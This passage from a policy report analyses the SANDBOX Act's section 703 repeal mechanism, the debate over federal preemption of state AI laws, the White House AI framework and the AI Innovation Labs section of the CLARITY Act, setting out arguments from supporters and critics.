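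### How this differs from ordinary repeal

An agency that wants to repeal its own rule must generally follow the procedure it used to issue the rule, according to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, also from the Congressional Research Service. That usually means publishing a proposal and considering public comments, though an agency can skip this step for "good cause". Anyone the repeal harms may be able to challenge the agency's reasons in court. Section 703 would give the public no right to comment, and a court could not strike down an act of Congress because the reasons for it were poor, but elected legislators would have to vote for the repeal.

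| | Repeal by the agency | Congressional Review Act | Section 703 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules | Any the agency has power to change | Recent rules | Rules of any age on the Director's list |
| Public comment | Usually required | Not required | Not required |
| Can it amend a rule? | Yes | No, only overturn it | Yes |
| Senate debate | None | Up to 10 hours | No stated limit |
| Can the agency restore the rule? | Yes, by a new rulemaking | Not in substantially the same form without a new law | Nothing in the bill prevents it |

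The last row makes repeal under section 703 less permanent than it sounds, because a later administration could write the same rule again. The agency might even have to do so if a statute requires the rule, since the resolution could repeal the rule but not change the statute.

Americans for Tax Reform compared the bill to rescissions, in which the president sends Congress a list of approved spending to cancel and Congress can agree by majority vote. Congress had canceled about $9 billion this way two months before Cruz introduced the bill. The comparison fits a process in which the executive branch draws up a list and Congress votes on it quickly, but it also suggests a different purpose from a sandbox. In the comment that the Senate Commerce Committee published, the group said the bill would help make "a list of every dumb rule standing in the way", which does not require testing. Digital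 Liberty likewise described the Director identifying a rule as a barrier and sending it to Congress for a repeal vote.

The Coalition says the process would turn temporary exemptions into "permanent industry carve-outs" with limited information and debate. The complaint about information is fair, since much of the evidence would come from the companies' own reports. "Carve-outs" is less accurate, because although an amendment could create an exception for AI, a full repeal would free every company from the rule, including those that do not use AI. Repeal would remove the unfair advantage that worries Nabil and Cato, along with the rule's protection for everyone. A rule that a driverless car does not need may still be essential for cars with drivers. Kraus says self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none, and he faults the bill for not favoring amendment over repeal.

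Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call the bill an "unprecedented mechanism" for broad federal deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a report published by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress on 22 September 2026, a year after the bill's introduction. Parts of the bill do have precedents in waiver laws, rescissions and the Congressional Review Act. The stronger case for calling it unprecedented is that one White House office could waive the rules of nearly any agency and then choose which of those rules to put before Congress for repeal.

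Nabil worries about nearly the opposite problem with section 703, that it would seldom change anything. He calls yearly reports and joint resolutions "too infrequent and politically cumbersome" and wants regular reviews that feed directly into the agencies' own rulemaking. The record of the Congressional Review Act partly supports him. According to a longer Congressional Research Service guide to that law, Congress had overturned only 20 rules by 2022, 16 of them in the Congress of 2017–2018. In every case, one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. By contrast, Cato cites a 2020 World Bank study in which half of the agencies with sandboxes reported revising regulations because of what they had learned.

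## The wider framework and later sandbox proposals

The Senate Commerce Committee presented the SANDBOX Act as the "first legislative proposal" under Cruz's framework. The rest of the framework was only an outline. The table compares its five parts with the advice Chilson and Smith gave the White House six months earlier.

| Part of the framework | What Congress would do | Closest idea from Chilson and Smith |
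|---|---|---|
| Unleash American innovation and long-term growth | Create the sandbox, speed up permits for AI infrastructure and open federal data sets to developers | All three |
| Protect free speech in the age of AI | Stop American and foreign governments from censoring Americans through AI | A warning that fear of lawsuits leads developers to narrow what their models will discuss |
| Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation | Set federal standards that prevent burdensome state rules, and resist foreign ones | Preemption, along with several other measures against state laws |
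| Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans | Act against scams and impersonation, and build on the Take It Down Act to protect schoolchildren | Liability for people who misuse AI rather than for those who build the models |
| Defend human value and dignity | Bring bioethics into federal AI policy and oppose AI-driven eugenics | None |

The framework's first and third parts, which would mostly remove or prevent rules, match the Institute's positions most closely. The fourth would add some rules, but the Institute's staff could accept rules of that kind, since Chilson and Smith praised a New York law that targets people who make and spread harmful deepfakes rather than the developers of image generators.

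### Would a federal waiver affect state law?

S. 2750 would do almost nothing about the patchwork of state AI laws, because a company with a waiver would still have to obey every one that applied to it. Preempting those laws would require a separate bill.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, disagrees. In *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills*, it says that such bills "function as a moratorium" because they block states from passing and enforcing their own AI laws. It cites S. 2750 and Wyoming Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which it classes as a civil immunity bill. It does not point to any provision of S. 2750 that would block a state, and the bill's disclaimer about laws outside the waiver suggests that it would not.

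A waiver could still leave a gap in a few fields where an older statute already limits the states. Federal law, for example, bars states from setting a vehicle safety standard that differs from a federal standard on the same point. If the maker of a driverless car received a waiver, the federal standard would stay in effect for other manufacturers, and the company could argue that the bar on different state standards did too. That might leave the car with no standard on that point. This problem would be much narrower than a moratorium on state AI laws.

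### The Institute's case against state AI laws

Chilson and Smith put conflicting state laws first in their March 2025 recommendations, ahead of the sandbox. They counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures at the end of February and expected over 1,000 by the end of the sessions. Most bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of legislators' interest than of companies' costs. As an example of an enacted law, they cited Colorado's "comprehensive" AI statute, which they said no one knew how to implement.

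They proposed to act on three fronts:

- **Executive orders.** Federal agencies would issue guidance on when a state's AI rules would cost it federal money, including semiconductor and broadband funds. Projects in states with friendlier rules would get federal permits sooner, and federal contractors would be exempt from state AI rules that hindered their work.
- **Legislation.** Congress would preempt restrictive state rules or prohibit certain kinds. It could also limit developers' liability for harm that other people cause with general-purpose models, or create a safe harbor.
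- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general would prepare to support private challenges under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade.

The safe harbor would be more generous than a waiver under S. 2750. A developer that followed a set of "light-touch practices" would be exempt from other state and federal regulatory requirements. Chilson and Smith did not mention an expiration date or any need for an application or an agency's consent.

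On 28 January 2026, Chilson and representatives of 42 other organizations signed a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Several of the groups, including NetChoice and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, had also endorsed the SANDBOX Act. The March comment carried a disclaimer, but the signers of this letter wrote "on behalf of our respective organizations", so the letter is much better evidence of the Institute's own position.

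The signers wanted Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a national framework. They argued that AI systems operate across state lines, so a few states could set the standard for everyone. They also argued that large firms can absorb the cost of complying with many different laws, while start-ups cannot. They did not name the laws or say how long "temporarily" would be, though a two-year pause on rules for model developers would be very different from a ten-year pause on every AI law.

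The signers argued that this would not leave AI unregulated because "existing laws and federal agencies continue to apply". This is a reasonable answer on its own, but the SANDBOX Act would weaken it by letting companies obtain waivers from rules that those agencies enforce. Preemption alone would leave the federal rule in place, and a waiver alone would leave state law in place. If Congress enacted both, a company could escape a federal rule and also the state AI law that might have covered the same harm. An injured customer would then have to rely on any remaining federal statute and on general law, such as negligence or fraud.

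### The White House framework and the charge of immunity

The White House published its own National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on 20 March 2026. The four-page document has seven sections, one of which calls for preemption. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) compares the framework to the term sheet that parties exchange early in a business deal. He argues that its brevity is misleading because each section takes a side in an existing dispute in Congress, such as those over children's safety and copyright. He also stresses that states would keep their generally applicable laws, control over zoning for AI infrastructure and authority over how their own agencies use AI.

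Some critics had called the framework "immunity" for AI companies and compared it to Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Chilson calls this "exactly backward". He writes that Section 230 limited liability under existing legal theories. The White House wanted to stop state legislatures from creating new duties and new grounds for lawsuits that would hold developers responsible for what third parties do. People could still sue AI companies under ordinary tort law.

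The distinction works for laws that no state has passed yet. But where a state has already given people a new right to sue a developer, preemption would take that right away. Chilson's own record also complicates his answer, because a year earlier he and Smith had suggested a liability limit quite close to Section 230, covering harm caused by third parties who use a model. His account of the White House framework can still be accurate, since the administration did not have to adopt his idea, but it is easy to see why critics expect preemption to lead to immunity.

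Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates on AI policy, opposed the framework on the day it came out. MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* quotes him calling it "Mad Max for the AI industry". Carson bases his argument on social media, where companies launched products first and the public discovered the harm later. His main objection is that the framework would both block state AI laws and urge Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for harm to children. If general law proved inadequate, then, neither the states nor Congress would readily provide something better.

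MacKenzie acknowledges that the White House wants existing child privacy protections and generally applicable laws to cover AI, which is the point Chilson relies on. So the two sides largely agree about which laws would survive, but disagree about whether those laws are enough. Chilson worries that new state laws will redirect enforcement from bad actors to wealthy companies, while Carson worries about harms that no law covers. In his article, Chilson says that the framework strongly protects children, but he does not address the objection about open-ended liability.

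Efforts to preempt state AI laws continued separately from the sandbox. By June 2026 the bill proposing preemption was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which more than 130 groups opposed, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins 130+ Groups Opposing Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2026).

### The waiver idea in 2026

In its framework, the White House also asked Congress to create sandboxes, which MacKenzie describes as a way to exempt AI companies from federal regulations. The administration had now supported Cruz's idea twice, first in the AI Action Plan. Neither MacKenzie nor Chilson connects the request to S. 2750. Chilson does not mention sandboxes when defending the framework, and neither did the signers of the January letter. Cruz reportedly planned a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber.

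The waiver idea got closer to a vote as part of a cryptocurrency bill, the CLARITY Act, which would divide the regulation of digital assets between two federal agencies. The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 9 in May, according to *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* (2026), from Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office. After that vote, Senate Republicans added a section on "AI Innovation Labs" in the text they released on 22 July, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) reports.

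Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, not Cruz, had proposed the labs in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). Section 10509 of the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act* would require six regulators each to set up a lab or assign the job to an existing office. They are the three bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation), the CFPB, and the federal agencies for credit unions and housing finance. Firms could begin applying a year after the bill became law. The official summary, the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), sets out what applicants would have to show.

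| | SANDBOX Act | AI Innovation Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Almost any business with an American base | Firms that one of the six financial regulators oversees |
| Use of AI | "In whole or in part" | "Substantial use" |
| What a waiver could lift | Rules and guidance from nearly any agency | Regulations that apply to a financial product, service or activity, excluding insurance |
| What the applicant must show | Benefits that outweigh three kinds of risk | A gain for the public interest, efficiency or competitiveness, and no systemic risk to the financial system |
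| Who decides | The agency, then the Director of OSTP on appeal | The firm's primary regulator |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that the official summary gives no role to OSTP, the White House office that could overrule an agency under S. 2750. This makes the labs closer to the sandboxes that Nabil recommended, run by regulators who know the industry, and to the agreements between companies and regulators that Chilson and Smith proposed in 2025. An applicant would also have to offer an "alternative compliance strategy", another way to meet the rule's purpose. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the strategy would need safeguards for consumers, for financial stability and against money laundering.

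Under the labs section, the lender that could not explain its credit decisions would apply to its own banking regulator if it were a bank, or to the CFPB if it had no banking regulator. A banking regulator might therefore receive a request about a rule that the CFPB wrote.

### Opposition to the labs

In December 2025, 64 groups wrote to oppose the House version of Rounds's bill, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *More than 60 Civil Rights, Consumer, Labor, Technology Organizations Oppose Legislation* (2025). After the section on labs was added to the CLARITY Act, a crypto bill, 78 groups opposed it in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which Americans for Financial Reform (2026) published on 31 July. The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen.

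The signers accept that AI could cut costs, catch fraud and widen access to financial services. Their best argument is that banks already use AI under existing law, in customer service, underwriting, trading and risk management, and so do not need exemptions. Supporters of a waiver should therefore be able to name the specific rules that stand in the way. But the argument does not prove that no such rules exist, because the uses that a rule prevents are not on the market.

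They list concrete harms: lending software could repeat past discrimination, an automated fraud system could wrongly freeze someone's account, and a bank could use an AI model that understates its own risks. The bill's test for systemic risk addresses the last most directly. A wrongly frozen account would hurt one customer badly without threatening the financial system, so that customer would depend on the consumer safeguards in the application.

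In places the letter describes a broader program than the one in the bill. The signers warn that "virtually any company that uses AI" could request full waivers of civil rights, consumer and investor protection laws. Under the bill, an applicant would have to be a regulated financial firm that makes substantial use of AI. That category is wide, though, because the CFPB oversees many companies that are not banks. The bill also defines a test project in terms of waiving or modifying a regulation, not a statute. The warnings about investors are harder to connect to this section, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would not run a lab under it. Another part of the bill would create a separate sandbox under the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, with tests of up to two years and a possible extension.

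A second coalition wrote to the Senate before a procedural vote on 15 September, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) reports. The Clarity Act needed 60 votes to advance and received 49, with 50 against. All Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

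The main disputes were about cryptocurrency, so the vote should not be counted as a defeat for AI sandboxes. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine had expected limits on officials' own digital assets to be among the biggest obstacles. The senators were also voting only on whether to take up the bill, as EconoTimes notes in *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). In mid-November, Lummis was still defending the bill against Democrats' complaints about a loophole for crypto tokens. Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) was then considering whether it could pass in the remaining weeks.

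### Where S. 2750 stands

Cruz's own bill had not advanced that far. It still had no cosponsors in June 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracker. There is no sign of a later vote or revised text, but the bill remained prominent enough for the Center for American Progress to publish a report against it in September 2026.

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. In early December, S. 2750 had about four weeks to pass both chambers. If it fails, Cruz or another member could reintroduce it in the new Congress, but it would have to start from the beginning. The CLARITY Act, including its labs section, faces the same deadline.
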